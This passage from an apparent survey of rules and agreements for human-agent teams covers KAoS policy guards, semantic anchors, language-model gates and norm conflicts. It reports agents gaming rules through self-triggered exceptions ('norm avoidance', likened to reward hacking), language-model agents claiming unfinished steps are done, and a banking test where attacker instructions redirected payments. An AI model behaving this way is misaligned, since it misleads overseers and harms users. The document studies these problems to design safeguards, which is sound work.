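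Shively and colleagues similarly describe working agreements as packages of goals, procedures and responsibilities that a team can specify offline and put into effect quickly. They compare these agreements to airlines' standard procedures, which allow pilots who have never met to quickly form a crew and fly together. In one example, the automation may follow a route by itself, but if it detects a possible hazard, it must ask a person to verify that it should continue. They suggest the preflight briefing as a natural time to define such agreements.

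A package like this is larger than the agreements van Diggelen and colleagues describe, but a team can break it down into several such agreements. For instance, the 500-metre line in the table is an obligation with the drone as debtor and the commander as creditor. The override is harder to express this way because it is meant to let the commander act without proposing anything or waiting for an acceptance.

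Transferring a task needs the most care, because the transfer has to be clear to both sides. Shively and colleagues consider letting the automation take over tasks when it detects that a pilot is overloaded, but they point out that it would then have to announce the change, which could distract the pilot at the worst moment. A button or dial operated by the pilot avoids this. It takes a little effort, but the pilot chooses when the task is transferred and knows that it has been.

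### Who may cancel

Van Diggelen and colleagues write that the actors involved can generally cancel an agreement, subject to any overarching rules. HATCL has a single Cancel message for this, although a creditor releasing a debtor is very different from a debtor withdrawing.

A creditor can usually release the debtor safely, as the soldier did at 10:15, unless the agreement is a rule that others have come to rely on. For example, a helicopter pilot might cross the village without looking out for drones because the commander has banned them from flying over it. If the commander lifts the ban, the pilot needs to know before the first drone arrives.

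A debtor that may cancel whenever it likes has committed to very little. UGV 2 could avoid every violation by cancelling its duty one second before each deadline. But if mud covers its camera at nine o'clock, it can't do what it accepted at 05:40, even if it is forbidden to cancel. The team could require the vehicle to report the problem as soon as it notices and leave it to the soldier to cancel the duty. The soldier would then know not to rely on the vehicle's silence, and could wait for another robot or search the house differently.

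In an office, it may be unclear who counts as the creditor. One participant in the study by Qadri and colleagues compared the agent to an intern with nine people telling it what to do. Teams in the study could withdraw the agent's access at any time by removing it from a chat or changing a document's permissions, and could tag a message to keep the agent from reading it. This is a reasonable model for shared agents. Anyone affected should be able to stop the agent quickly, but changing a standing rule or restarting the agent can wait for one named person. An airborne machine must respond to a stop command by doing something safe, such as holding position.

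### When the person is the debtor

People can also owe duties to agents, as Lawrence could in the earlier example. A soldier might agree to tell the robot before leaving the house, or a commander might agree to classify contacts within 30 seconds. Shively and colleagues note that a working agreement should specify which person is responsible for an act, since assigning a duty to "the crew" may leave no one responsible for it.

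An agent that proposes duties to people takes up their time, even when they refuse. The agent at Google's host company sometimes interrupted lively chat discussions to suggest a meeting. One participant complained that this created a "social obligation", because colleagues had to turn down a meeting that neither of them had wanted. An agent's proposal should therefore lapse if nobody answers it, and never count as accepted. The company handled consent better when it introduced the agent. Each team member had to sign an opt-in agreement before the agent joined the team, and the agent could start private conversations only with those who had agreed to them.

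The agent also needs a plan for when a person fails to meet an obligation, because it has little power to make anyone comply. Usually it can remind the person, call somebody else or carry on in a safe way. In aviation, Shively and colleagues expect the human pilot to remain in command for the foreseeable future, but suggest that the automation might have authority to take control if the pilot is incapacitated or, in extreme cases, departs from the flight plan without a plausible explanation. This authority has to be settled before take-off, because an unconscious pilot can't accept a proposal. A pilot with bad intentions would reject the rule or cancel it in flight, so the airline or its regulator would have to impose it and exempt it from the pilot's override.

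## Connecting a written rule to the agent's decisions

Once an agent accepts a rule, some mechanism has to translate the rule's wording into changes in the agent's behaviour. The choice of mechanism determines whether the agent can break the rule, who can edit the rule later, and how much of the agent's software a developer has to modify.

### Four places where a rule can take effect

Van Diggelen and colleagues compared three places to put the beeping rule: in the robot's program, in the definition of "move", or in a separate policy applied by a layer outside the program. An agent can also consider a rule as it plans.

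| Place | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's code | It needs no other software | Only someone with the source code can see or change it |
| The agent's reasoning | The agent can plan around the rule from the start | The agent must be able to reason about rules, and may decide to break one |
| A layer that intercepts actions | It works for simple agents and for agents of different makes | It acts at the last moment, and only on actions that pass through it |
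| The definitions of terms | One edit updates every rule that uses the term | The edit may change rules that nobody meant to change |

Reasoning and interception differ mainly in when the rule takes effect. A drone that takes the no-fly rule into account when it plans will route around the village from the start. A drone with only an intercepting layer may fly to the edge of the village, stop, and have too little battery left for the detour. But the layer still works if the planner contains an error, so a team has good reason to use both for its most important bans.

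Van der Vecht and colleagues add an organization's rules to an agent's reasoning as a module separate from the agent's own rules. The agent can then reason about both sets and decide which rule takes priority. In their view, agents should follow the organization's guidelines but are not forced to.

Definitions usually support rules in the other three places. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, gives the example of a traffic code that forbids proceeding at a red light but permits a right turn if it is safe. A human driver sees at once that the permission is an exception to the ban, but a self-driving car needs a definition that counts turning right as proceeding. It also needs a definition of "safe", such as one that counts coming within one metre of another object as unsafe.

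### How KAoS carries a policy from a sentence to a robot

KAoS, the system behind the beeping example, intercepts actions. Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *New Developments in Ontology-Based Policy Management*, describe an architecture with three layers. The top layer shows people a readable sentence, the middle one stores the policy in a logical language for analysis, and the bottom one uses a compact form for fast checks. The beeping rule passes through them like this:

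1. A developer adds the rule's terms to the shared vocabulary, which already contains more than 100 general classes and properties.
2. An administrator builds the policy by choosing words from menus. The basic pattern is that an actor is authorized, forbidden or obliged to perform an action with certain attributes. The editor offers only choices that fit the sentence so far.
3. A directory service stores the policy and compares it with the existing ones. It rejects a policy that contradicts another of equal rank and suggests how to resolve the conflict.
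4. The service converts the policy into a table of attributes and acceptable values.
5. It sends the table to the guards that are responsible for robots. A guard is a program that answers questions about policies, and each robot in the example carries one.
6. When a robot is about to move, software on the robot intercepts the movement and describes it to the guard, which compares the description with its policies in order of priority.
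7. The guard returns the obligation to beep. The robot beeps and then moves.

The guard's check takes a few milliseconds because the slow logical analysis happens earlier, when somebody adds or changes a policy. Guards can also save their policies and restart without a connection to the directory. This would suit the underwater vehicles in the mine-hunting scenario, although they could not receive new policies until they regained contact.

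If a policy forbids the intended action, the guard returns an error that normally identifies the policy. The guard can also return limits before the agent has settled the details of an action. For example, a radio that describes a planned transmission gets back the maximum power and the frequencies allowed in that area, and can choose freely within them. Where no policy applies, the guard follows a default that the administrator sets for each group of agents. Uszok and colleagues call a group "tyrannical" if it forbids everything that is not authorized, and "laissez-faire" if it permits everything that is not forbidden.

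Step 4 must also connect abstract terms to the software's actual functions. Suppose a policy covers publishing weather reports, but the program has only a general "publish" function. KAoS turns the policy into a restriction on "publish" that applies when the item is a weather report.

A guard can check only the actions that the application's developer has described to it. The developer also has to write the code that carries out obligations. Guards don't observe the world, so a rule that depends on the weather needs a separate program to report the weather. In the Mars prototype of van Diggelen and colleagues, the agents' own code consulted the guard, then ran the required action or left out the forbidden one. If a developer had forgotten to include this consultation, the agent would have ignored every policy.

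KAoS policies are called "enforceable", but how enforceable they are depends on where the agent's actions are intercepted. If the robot's platform holds every motor command until the guard has checked it, the agent's program can't skip the check. If the agent's program has to call the guard itself, the check depends on that program making the call every time.

KAoS has also run outside simulations. In one field exercise, two people and five robots used its policies to coordinate a search for an intruder on a Navy pier. Uszok and colleagues cite the exercise as evidence of the system's maturity, but don't compare the team's performance with and without the policies.

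### Semantic anchors

Each make of robot has its own commands and variables, so a term in a written rule, such as "turn left", must be mapped to a variable or function inside the particular agent. Van Diggelen and colleagues call this mapping a semantic anchor. It runs within the agent's own system.

One example is a robot whose program endlessly repeats three steps: turn left, turn right, move straight. A teammate wants to prohibit left turns, but the program has no way to switch them off. The developer therefore adds a variable, `tl_permitted`, and changes the program so that the robot turns left only while the variable is true. The semantic anchor translates the prohibition into the instruction `tl_permitted = false`.

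The rule now works, but it stops the robot from making progress. If every turn is 90 degrees, the original robot drives in a straight line, because each right turn cancels the left turn before it. With left turns forbidden, the robot turns right before every stretch and drives around in a square. It has no goal and no planner, so it can't look for another route that the rule permits. An agreement that leaves an agent free to choose another way to act is useful only if the agent can find one.

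In the other example, the robot has no such variable and decides where to go using a map that scores the desirability of each position. The anchor gives a low score to the ground on the robot's left. The developer doesn't have to add a flag to the program, but the translation alters the rule, because a ban on turning becomes a low score for certain positions. The anchor also has to update the map whenever the robot turns, because different ground is then on its left.

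Anchors can also carry information from the agent to the team. In the drone prototype, an anchor publishes events from a drone, such as detecting a potentially hostile contact, in terms the rest of the team uses. Van Diggelen and colleagues point out that a team can communicate only the kinds of information it can anchor in the agent. A drone whose software has no usable value for its altitude can't follow a rule about altitude and should reject one when somebody proposes it.

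### Why a low score is not a ban

The desirability map creates a preference, which the agent weighs against its other preferences. An illustration with invented numbers shows how this can defeat a prohibition. Suppose UAV 3 chooses the route with the lowest total cost. The route over the village costs 10 and the detour costs 18. The anchor adds a penalty to the village route:

| Penalty | Cost over the village | Cost of the detour | Route the drone chooses |
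|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 18 | Over the village |
| 5 | 15 | 18 | Over the village |
| 8 | 18 | 18 | Either, since the costs are equal |
| 9 | 19 | 18 | The detour |

Only a penalty above 8 (18 − 10) reliably changes the drone's choice. With a penalty of 5, the drone still flies over the village, even though the commander has a record of the accepted ban and the drone's map contains the penalty.

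A penalty of 9 isn't safe either. If a headwind raises the cost of the detour to 25 and leaves the other route at 10, the drone will cross the village unless the penalty exceeds 15. The necessary penalty changes with the weather, the battery and the destination, so a developer who picks one number is deciding how much extra cost the drone will accept before it breaks the rule.

The developer could remove the village from the map so that the planner can never choose a route across it. This makes the ban absolute, but if wind blows the drone over the village, the planner may find no route out, because every route would start at a location missing from its map.

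Another solution is to compare routes first by time over the village and only then by cost. The drone then chooses the detour, which spends zero seconds over the village, whether its cost is 25 or 250. A drone that is already over the village can still choose the quickest way out. A simple penalty is still right for a weaker rule, such as "avoid the village unless the detour is very long", but the written agreement should then include that exception.

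### Can a developer add teamwork without altering the agent?

Van Diggelen and colleagues start from the idea that a developer can build a human-agent team "without changing the internal capabilities of the autonomous system". They intend their teamwork software layer to connect to an existing agent, even one already in use. The left-turn example does not fit this claim well, because the developer had to edit the robot's program before the rule could have any effect.

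The claim is still defensible on a narrow reading, because the robot's capabilities haven't changed. It can turn left as well as before, and only the condition for doing so is new. But a team that has bought a closed product can't make even this small edit, and a safety-critical machine may need testing again afterwards. The map example supports the claim better because the robot already had a variable that the anchor could use. Even there, the anchor is inside the robot's system and changes an input to its decisions.

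A developer can add teamwork to an agent only if the agent already has suitable points of attachment. Before buying an agent, a team should therefore ask the manufacturer which actions, places and conditions external rules can refer to. The written rule can still be the same for every make of robot, with a separate anchor connecting it to each.

For a closed product, the team might instead block left-turn commands between the program and the motors. The program would run unaltered, but it might not detect that a command had failed. If it estimates the robot's heading by counting its own commands, it will calculate that the robot faces forward when it actually faces right. An error message from the blocking layer, like the one a KAoS guard returns, helps only if the program contains code to handle it.

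### Preventing violations or dealing with them afterwards

Researchers call an institution regimented if its software makes violations impossible. The alternative is to let agents break a rule and then hold them accountable, for example by having them explain themselves, make up for the harm or lose a privilege.

In *OperettA*, Okouya and Dignum (2008) argue that full regimentation conflicts with both autonomy requirements. Their example is EIDE, a set of tools built around ISLANDER, a formalism for specifying fully regimented institutions.

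ISLANDER's fixed protocols explain why it was judged to fail the collaboration autonomy requirement. It is less clear why it was judged to fail on internal autonomy, since a ban can be independent of a drone's design even if a guard enforces it. Regimentation fails this requirement only if internal autonomy also includes the agent's own decision whether to comply. If it does, a work agreement that a guard enforces without exception would also compromise the agent's autonomy, contrary to what van Diggelen and colleagues claim.

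In *Dimensions of Organizational Coordination*, Jensen, Aldewereld and Dignum separate two choices that designers often make together. The first is whether agents reason about the organization's rules themselves or leave this to middleware, a program between the agents that hands out tasks. The second is whether to admit only agents that want to fulfil the organization's objectives, which makes a system "restricted", or to allow agents with other desires and sanction violations, which makes it "regulated". Middleware and restricted systems are the simpler options.

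Jensen and colleagues give the example of a fight between football fans, with police officers and medics at the scene. Middleware can assign each medic to the nearest injured person. But it has little information about the medics' beliefs and desires, so it may send a medic into the middle of the fight even though that medic wants to avoid it. A medic agent that reasons for itself has more autonomy and can stay away, but if the fight never stops and every medic makes the same decision, nobody rescues the person in the middle. Jensen and colleagues built only restricted systems, in which the agents want to achieve the objectives, and left the harder case of unwilling agents for later.

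Software can usually prevent a forbidden action more easily than it can compel a required one, because it only has to block something. It can enforce the beeping rule in the same way, by blocking the robot's movement until it has beeped. It can't enforce UGV 2's duty to report a hostile target within five seconds by blocking an action, but it can send the report itself, if it has the necessary information, or pass the duty to another agent. KAoS has optional components that monitor whether agents fulfil their obligations, notify the people responsible about apparent violations, and delegate obligations to others.

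Regimentation suits a rule best when one violation would do serious harm and the software can recognize it reliably. A boundary defined by coordinates meets the second condition, as long as the drone's positioning works. Regimentation suits a rule with many legitimate exceptions much less well. If a soldier lies wounded in the village, a regimented drone can't fly over to look for him until somebody lifts the ban, even if the commander would approve at once. Allowing the drone to break the ban and report it would solve this problem but expose the villagers to the drone's mistakes. It is probably better to keep the block and let the commander lift it with a single command.

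### Learned agents and a judge outside the network

Van Diggelen and colleagues left open how to anchor a rule in a neural network. Written rules use symbols, each of which stands for one thing. A neural network represents a thing as a pattern of activity spread over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. The developer of a network that steers a robot is therefore unlikely to find a variable for left turns to set to false.

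One way around the problem is to leave the network unchanged and have a separate program check its actions. Neufeld does this for an agent that learns by reinforcement, trying actions and gradually favouring those that earn more reward. At each step, a "normative supervisor" turns the situation into a list of facts, adds the written rules and uses a theorem prover to work out which actions they forbid. The supervisor can remove forbidden actions from the agent's choices. If every action is forbidden, it recommends those that violate the rules least. It needs no model of how the environment works, but somebody has to supply a function that labels each situation with the facts that hold in it, which is much of what a semantic anchor does.

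The supervisor can also train the agent to avoid forbidden actions by penalizing each one. Neufeld tested this on a version of Pac-Man in which eating ghosts raises the score but violates a rule. The agent learned to comply regardless of the size of the penalty. One of the two training methods ranks compliance above the score, much like the drone that compares time over the village before it compares costs, so no one has to guess how large the penalty must be.

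*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) replaces the theorem prover with a structured argument among stakeholders. Consider the rule that a car must not stop on the road. A taxi company argues that taxis are exempt, but only while in service. The police argue that the exemption shouldn't apply on a high-speed road or when a parking space is nearby. The software determines which arguments hold up against the others, and the agent receives a value of −1 if it has broken a rule that still applies and 0 otherwise. People can inspect the arguments to see why an action counted as a violation, but the network that learned from these values remains opaque.

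An operator can also mark rules as on, off or undecided, and the agent adapts its behaviour because it was trained with such marks. These marks are similar to the left-turn variable in the simple robot. Alcaraz notes that an operator can't change or add rules after training, because the agent would not understand what to do. A team could therefore activate an agreement from a prepared list between two house searches, but could not create a new one.

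The mark is also a target for attackers, who could switch a rule off. Alcaraz suggests making the most sensitive rules impossible to override.

Training can also teach an agent to get around a rule instead of following it. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent finds an unintended way to score well. For example, a taxi might switch its sign to "in service" just to qualify for an exception that lets it stop on the road. This breaks no rule, but the designer didn't intend the exception to be used that way. An agreement should therefore avoid exceptions that the debtor can trigger by itself, or forbid triggering them for that purpose.

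### Rules for language models, in text and in gates

A team can give a language model a rule as an ordinary sentence in its instructions. This needs no variable, retraining or formal notation, so the team can add an agreement within seconds. But the sentence works only if the model takes it into account at the right moment. *StateGate* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in long tasks, agents may skip a required step or claim without evidence that a step is done.

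They propose moving suitable rules out of the text and into gates, which are checks that an ordinary program carries out. A rule qualifies only if it passes four tests:

- A program can decide whether somebody has followed the rule. "Be tactful" fails this test.
- Lasting evidence, such as a file, shows whether the agent complied. "Think about the risks first" fails if the thinking leaves no trace.
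- The rule matters at a boundary between stages of the task, where the program can stop the agent and check.
- Deleting the sentence from the instructions loses nothing else. A sentence that also gives the model background knowledge has to stay.

Huang and colleagues prove that compliance with a gate doesn't depend on how much text the language model has to process, whereas in their mathematical model a written instruction has less effect as the text grows. The proof covers only how the gate operates, so it can't guarantee that the gate expresses what the rule's author meant.

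The translation can go badly wrong. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to turn written company policies into gates. One clause required the agent to authenticate a customer before doing anything else. The resulting gate blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools the agent needed for authentication, so no conversation could get started. Another gate required the customer's confirmation for eight tools that only look things up, such as one that checks the status of a flight.

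Their system therefore tests each candidate rule with an ordinary program before using it. The program checks, for example, that a rule doesn't block the tool needed to satisfy it and refers only to information the tool receives. For an airline's policy, these structural checks repaired or rejected 37% of the 79 candidates, and only 10 rules passed the whole process. A more capable model made some of the same kinds of mistakes. Another test applies the rules to recordings of the agent working without them. In a trial domain, this test found a rule that would have refused 95.9% of the calls to one tool in conversations that had ended successfully.

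The finished gate relies only on tool results and the customer's messages, so the model can't pass it by claiming that the customer has agreed. It decides in microseconds, and it cut the share of data-changing calls that broke the airline's policy from 66.3% to 2.6%.

A gate checks only whether an action satisfies its rule, so it can block legitimate actions and allow harmful ones. In a banking test, a rule allowed payments only to recipients whom the user had named or paid before. It blocked every payment to an attacker's account, but it also blocked payment of a legitimate bill because the account number appeared only in the bill. In a few cases, an attacker's instructions led the agent to send money to someone the user had paid before, which the rule allowed.

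*NOMOS* mostly blocks actions. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) describes a system that can also work out which actions an agent must still take. The system supervises a language model that operates a simulated car. Under one rule, when the agent switches on the air conditioning, it must close every window that is more than 20% open. The system translates this rule into a threshold of 20, a command for closing a window and a tool that reads the window positions.

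Suppose the driver's window is 25% open, the passenger's 100%, and the rear windows 0% and 10%. If the model proposes only to switch on the air conditioning, the system holds the proposal back and returns two exact commands, one for the driver's window and one for the passenger's. The system also simulates the model's proposals, so if the model proposes opening all the windows to 50% with the air conditioning on, the system detects the violation before any window moves. The model then revises its proposal, and the system checks it again.

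In a test with 30 tasks and three attempts at each, the agent succeeded at least once on 24 tasks, compared with 20 for the organizers' basic agent. It succeeded in all three attempts on 16 tasks, compared with 15. Each turn took 19.2 seconds instead of 3.2, a long wait for a driver, and each attempt processed more than four times as much text. The gates handled invented identifiers and invalid commands well. They did worse with ambiguous requests, because a program can check whether the agent asked a question but can't tell whether one was needed.

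*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes small hand-written checks that can raise an agent's success rate as well as its compliance, because they block wrong changes that would make the task impossible to complete. For example, an airline agent that cancels the wrong booking may be unable to restore it, but if a check blocks the cancellation, the agent can try again.

A gate at the point of action checks the rules only after the model has made its plan. Dam, Mahala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams*, propose checking rules at three points in an agent's reasoning. A programming agent would reject or revise a goal that involved storing users' private input. When choosing among plans, it would discard one that wrote a secret access key into the code. While carrying out the plan, it would watch for accidental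 violations, such as a badly configured tool that records users' internet addresses, and remove the data. The design would give a language-model agent the kind of explicit rule reasoning that van der Vecht and colleagues gave to simpler agents. Dam and colleagues have built the core of the individual agent, but the work on rules within a team and the tests with human developers are still only planned.

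*GAVEL* (2026) comes closest to a semantic anchor inside a neural network. It lets people write readable rules about a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. A rule can respond when the model is processing a concept such as planning a crime, whatever words appear in its output. Like the anchor that publishes a drone's sightings, this kind carries information out of the network, and another mechanism has to stop the action. Different networks represent the same concept by different patterns, so a team that replaces its model can keep the written rule but has to connect its terms to the new model's activations.

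## Duties shared by a team and rules that conflict

A developer can connect a duty to an agent only if somebody has decided which agent owes it. A team usually can't decide this in advance for a duty as broad as "ensure safety". The team also has to expect that sensible rules will sometimes conflict.

### Why no single agent can own "ensure safety"

If every robot must beep before it moves, one robot's beep doesn't fulfill another's obligation. A collective obligation instead binds the team as a whole, so when a team must keep its members safe and one member rescues another, nobody else has to repeat the rescue.

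In their 2010 paper, van Diggelen and colleagues explain why safety on a Mars mission has to be a collective obligation. A designer who writes the rules before the mission doesn't know which emergency will occur, where each astronaut will be or whose skills the response will need. If the designer assigns the duty to the surgeon, the surgeon may be the casualty and unable to fulfill it. If each member has the duty separately, several may start conflicting plans and send the same rover to different places.

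A duty that belongs to everyone carries the opposite risk, because each member may wait for somebody else to act. Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore wrote rules that turn the collective obligation into individual ones when an emergency occurs. For a team with a leader, there are four:

1. The leader must adopt the team's collective obligations as its own.
2. Members must notify the leader when they observe an event that triggers such an obligation.
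3. The leader may ask members to perform actions.
4. The leader may create plans.

The last rule gives the leader considerable power, because a new plan changes what the other agents may do to fulfil the duty.

If the team has no leader, or the leader is unavailable, a member that learns of the emergency and knows it can fulfil the duty must become the leader. A member that can't fulfil it must alert the whole team, unless a teammate has already done so. To become leader, an agent registers with a central directory, which refuses the request if the team already has a leader. This keeps two agents from taking charge at once, but it means that the first capable agent to register becomes leader, and that agent may not be the best one.

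These rules leave a gap if nobody on the team can fulfil the duty. The first observer alerts everyone, the others have no reason to repeat the alert, and no rule requires anyone to do more. A team using these rules should add a final duty, such as calling for outside help if nobody has taken the lead within 30 seconds.

The remaining rules keep the steps of a plan in order. An agent that finishes a requested action must notify the agent that requested it. But if it knows which agent performs the next step, it must notify that agent and does not have to notify the requester. KAoS gives this exception a higher priority than the general rule.

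### Three choices and eight kinds of team

Van Diggelen and colleagues let a team's designer make three choices, each of which moves authority towards the centre or towards the members.

The designer can appoint a team leader beforehand or let any capable member volunteer when the need arises. The designer also chooses whether the leader asks a named agent to do each task or asks the group and lets its members decide who does it.

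The third choice is who coordinates the plan. The requester can wait for each step to finish before requesting the next, or it can hand out all the steps at once and leave the members to tell one another when to start. In the second case, the members have more control over the work but need to know more about it. If the requester coordinates, an agent may not know that its task is part of a larger plan.

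With two options for each choice, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of team:

| Leader | Requests go to | Who keeps the steps in order | Choices that favour member autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointed | Named agents | The requester | 0 |
| Appointed | Named agents | The members | 1 |
| Appointed | The group | The requester | 1 |
| Volunteer | Named agents | The requester | 1 |
| Appointed | The group | The members | 2 |
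| Volunteer | Named agents | The members | 2 |
| Volunteer | The group | The requester | 2 |
| Volunteer | The group | The members | 3 |

The count in the last column follows the researchers' ranking, in which members have more autonomy the further their team is from the most centralized type. The count gives the three choices equal weight, though they may not be equally important. For example, a member might never use the freedom to volunteer as leader but use the freedom to help coordinate the plan on every task.

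A designer can change the type without reprogramming the agents. The designer only has to choose whether to appoint a leader and whether to impose each of two bans. One bans requests that leave coordination to the members, and the other bans requests to the team as a whole.

"Member autonomy" in this scheme means a share in leading, allocating and coordinating, but not the freedom to refuse. Even in the team with the most autonomy, a capable member has to take the lead if nobody else has. The rules are imposed policies, so this team shows that an organization can give its agents a lot of authority without asking for their consent.

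Van Diggelen and colleagues don't recommend one type for every situation. Central authority lets the designer give the most important tasks to the best agents, and may make it easier to identify who was responsible when something goes wrong. But the team can stop functioning if it loses its leader, and a leader far from the scene may know less than the people there. Sending reports up and orders down also takes time. Van Diggelen and colleagues mention a line of succession as a compromise but didn't include it in their scheme.

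### The failed spacesuit

The researchers tried the rules in a simulated Mars mission with five astronauts and two rovers. Herman is in the habitat, and Anne and Albert are outside with the rovers. Benny and Brenda are collecting rocks when Benny's spacesuit fails, putting him at risk of hypothermia.

In the most centralized team, Herman is the appointed leader, so Brenda must notify him. He adopts the duty to ensure safety and makes a plan. He asks Rover 1 to bring Benny to the habitat and waits for it to report that it has finished. He then asks Albert to operate, waits again, and asks Anne to nurse the patient.

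The team with the most member autonomy has no leader when the suit fails. Brenda notifies all six teammates, including Benny. Anne takes the lead, makes the plan and sends the whole team three requests at once: bring Benny to the habitat, then operate on him, then nurse him. Rover 1 takes the first task, Albert the second and Herman the third. Rover 1 and Albert each notify the team when they finish, so the next member can begin.

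Both teams carry out the same plan, but the centralized team exchanges fewer messages. Its published log contains seven: Brenda's alert, three requests and three reports. The other team's log contains six separate alerts and five messages to the whole team. If each team message reaches six members, the members receive 36 messages. The advantage is that everyone in that team knows about the emergency and can step in. If Herman had fainted in the centralized team and the software still listed him as available, Brenda's alert would have gone to someone who couldn't act on it.

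The demonstration shows that changing a few rules can make the same simple agents produce either sequence. Van Diggelen and colleagues give no completion times, error rates or other performance figures, so readers can't tell which team performs better. They publish logs for only two of the eight types. The astronauts were also programs, so the test can't show whether real people would follow the rules under stress.

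Every step in the two logs succeeds, and the researchers leave plan failure and replanning to future work, which is a serious omission for an emergency procedure. If Rover 1 broke down on the way to Benny, Herman would receive no report, and the rules don't tell him how long to wait or what to do next. Failure would be even harder to notice in a team whose leader assigns tasks to named agents and leaves them to coordinate, because that leader hears nothing until the last step is finished and can't tell a breakdown from a slow journey. The researchers suggest that members could notify the leader when a requested action fails. A rover that has lost all power can't do that, so each request should also have a deadline.

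### Finding conflicts before the rules take effect

The exception in the coordination rules works because its author foresaw that two duties would clash, but other clashes are harder to foresee. *Modeling Normative Multi-Agent Systems from a Kelsenian Perspective* (2017) presents a classification by Hamner Hill that helps to explain why. In a normative contradiction, the rules are logically inconsistent, as when one requires what another forbids. In a normative collision, the rules are logically consistent, but following one defeats the other. Normative competition is a conflict between separate systems of rules, such as those of an army and a civil aviation authority.

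*Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (Joyce, 2020) gives examples of conflicting rules for an imaginary shop employee called Andy. Andy may not disclose confidential information to other companies, but he must share information about a joint project with one of them. This conflict is clear from the rules themselves. Andy must also answer the phone immediately when a customer calls, and serve customers at the cash register from 10 to 11. These duties conflict only if the phone rings while he is serving someone.

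Joyce represents each rule as a point and draws a line between any two that conflict. Andy has six rules, and his graph has two lines, one for each of the pairs above. He can therefore follow at most four rules at once: the two that conflict with nothing and one from each pair. Joyce resolves such conflicts before the agent starts work, so that it doesn't have to reason about its rules later.

According to *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017), an obligation and a prohibition conflict if they require and forbid the same action during overlapping periods. A ban on flying over a village from 06:00 to 18:00 doesn't conflict with a duty to photograph it from above at 19:00. Checking *n* rules for conflicts means comparing *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. For 20 rules that is 190 pairs, which a program can easily compare.

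Comparing rules in pairs, however, can miss conflicts among three or more rules. Suppose a drone with 80 minutes of battery has to inspect three bridges, and each inspection takes 30 minutes. The battery lasts long enough for any two inspections but not for all three. A graph that draws lines only between pairs of conflicting rules would have no lines here, although the drone can't fulfil all its duties. A team can find such conflicts by running the agent's planner on the whole set of rules.

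Software that reasons with standard deontic logic can't simply tolerate a conflict it has missed. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) defines a conflict between *p* and *q* as a situation in which

O(*p*) and O(*q*) hold, but *p* and *q* are not possible together.

The logic combines the two duties into O(*p* and *q*). Because *p* and *q* cannot both be true, together they imply every other statement. Duties extend to whatever follows from them, so the software can derive O(*r*) for any *r*. For example, a drone that must be both inside and outside a zone would also have a duty to crash. Ranking the duties can resolve the conflict. If O(*p*) is weaker than O(*q*), the agent gets the permission P(not *p*), which releases it from the weaker duty.

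### A truck drives into the no-fly zone

An invented case shows how a team could set such a ranking. At 05:30, the base commander imposes the no-fly zone around the village, a square 1,000 metres wide. At 11:10, a platoon leader orders UAV 3 to follow a suspicious truck. Five minutes later, the truck enters the zone from the west and drives straight through the middle at 10 metres per second.

A program that compared only the wording of the two rules would find no contradiction, because following a truck doesn't normally involve this village. How long the rules conflict depends on what "follow" means. If the drone must stay within 100 metres of the truck, it can't obey both rules while the truck crosses the middle 800 metres of the zone, which takes 80 seconds. If the drone only has to keep the truck in view, and its camera has a range of 400 metres, the rules conflict only for the middle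 200 metres, or 20 seconds.

A single drone would lose the truck for longer than that. At 15 metres per second, UAV 3 needs over two minutes to fly around to the other side of the zone, and the truck crosses the zone in 100 seconds. Under a collective obligation, UAV 3 and UAV 4 would share the duty to watch the truck. One could wait on each side, and they would lose sight of the truck for only 20 seconds, provided that no building blocks the view.

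For those 20 seconds, the drones still need to know which rule takes priority. Joyce describes three common principles, and they don't agree:

| Principle | Which rule wins | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The higher authority prevails | The ban | The commander outranks the platoon leader |
| The more recent rule prevails | The order to follow | The platoon leader gave it more than five hours after the ban |
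| The more specific rule prevails | Neither | The ban covers one place and every task, while the order covers one truck and every place |

The principle of specificity works better in an example that Joyce takes from the philosopher John Horty. One rule forbids eating with your fingers, and another tells you to eat asparagus that way. The second rule is clearly an exception to the first because eating asparagus is a special case of eating, whereas following a truck isn't a special case of flying over a village.

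Following the more recent instruction makes sense when the same person has changed their mind. In an example from *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024), your sister told you weeks ago not to help her cook, but has just asked you to help with the vegetables. A platoon leader's later order doesn't mean the commander has changed his mind about the village. A reasonable policy for the drones is to compare authority first and to use recency only between instructions from the same source.

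Joyce distinguishes dropping the losing rule from curtailing it, which limits the rule without eliminating it. If UAV 3 drops its duty at the edge of the zone, it has no reason to look for the truck on the other side. If it curtails the duty, the duty lapses only while the truck can't be seen from any permitted position, and then resumes. Curtailment is clearly better here, and the platoon leader could write it into the order from the start by requiring UAV 3 to keep the truck in view whenever this is possible from outside the zone.

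Developers of language models use a similar ranking. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes publicly how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions at five levels of authority. Root rules come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, the instructions of the developer who builds an application, those of the user, and finally guidelines, which context alone can override. At the same level, a later instruction replaces an earlier one. OpenAI reorganized the document around five values in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the ranking "fundamentally unchanged". He also notes a new instruction not to get around a prohibition through delegation, which would stop UAV 3 from asking another drone to cross the village for it. If the commander were the developer and the platoon leader the user, the ban would take priority here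 too. Because the ranking depends on who gave an instruction, a model that follows it does not need to agree with the user about which rule matters more. However, models do not always follow the Model Spec. OpenAI measured overall compliance of 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, an earlier model, and 72% for GPT-4o.

### When no priority applies

A ranking can't settle every conflict, because two rules may have the same rank. Under the 2025 Model Spec, a model should default to inaction when two root-level principles conflict. Inaction is usually safe when an obligation conflicts with a prohibition, since the agent at least respects the prohibition. It is a poor choice when two obligations conflict, because the agent then fails at both, as Andy would if he neither answered the phone nor served the customer.

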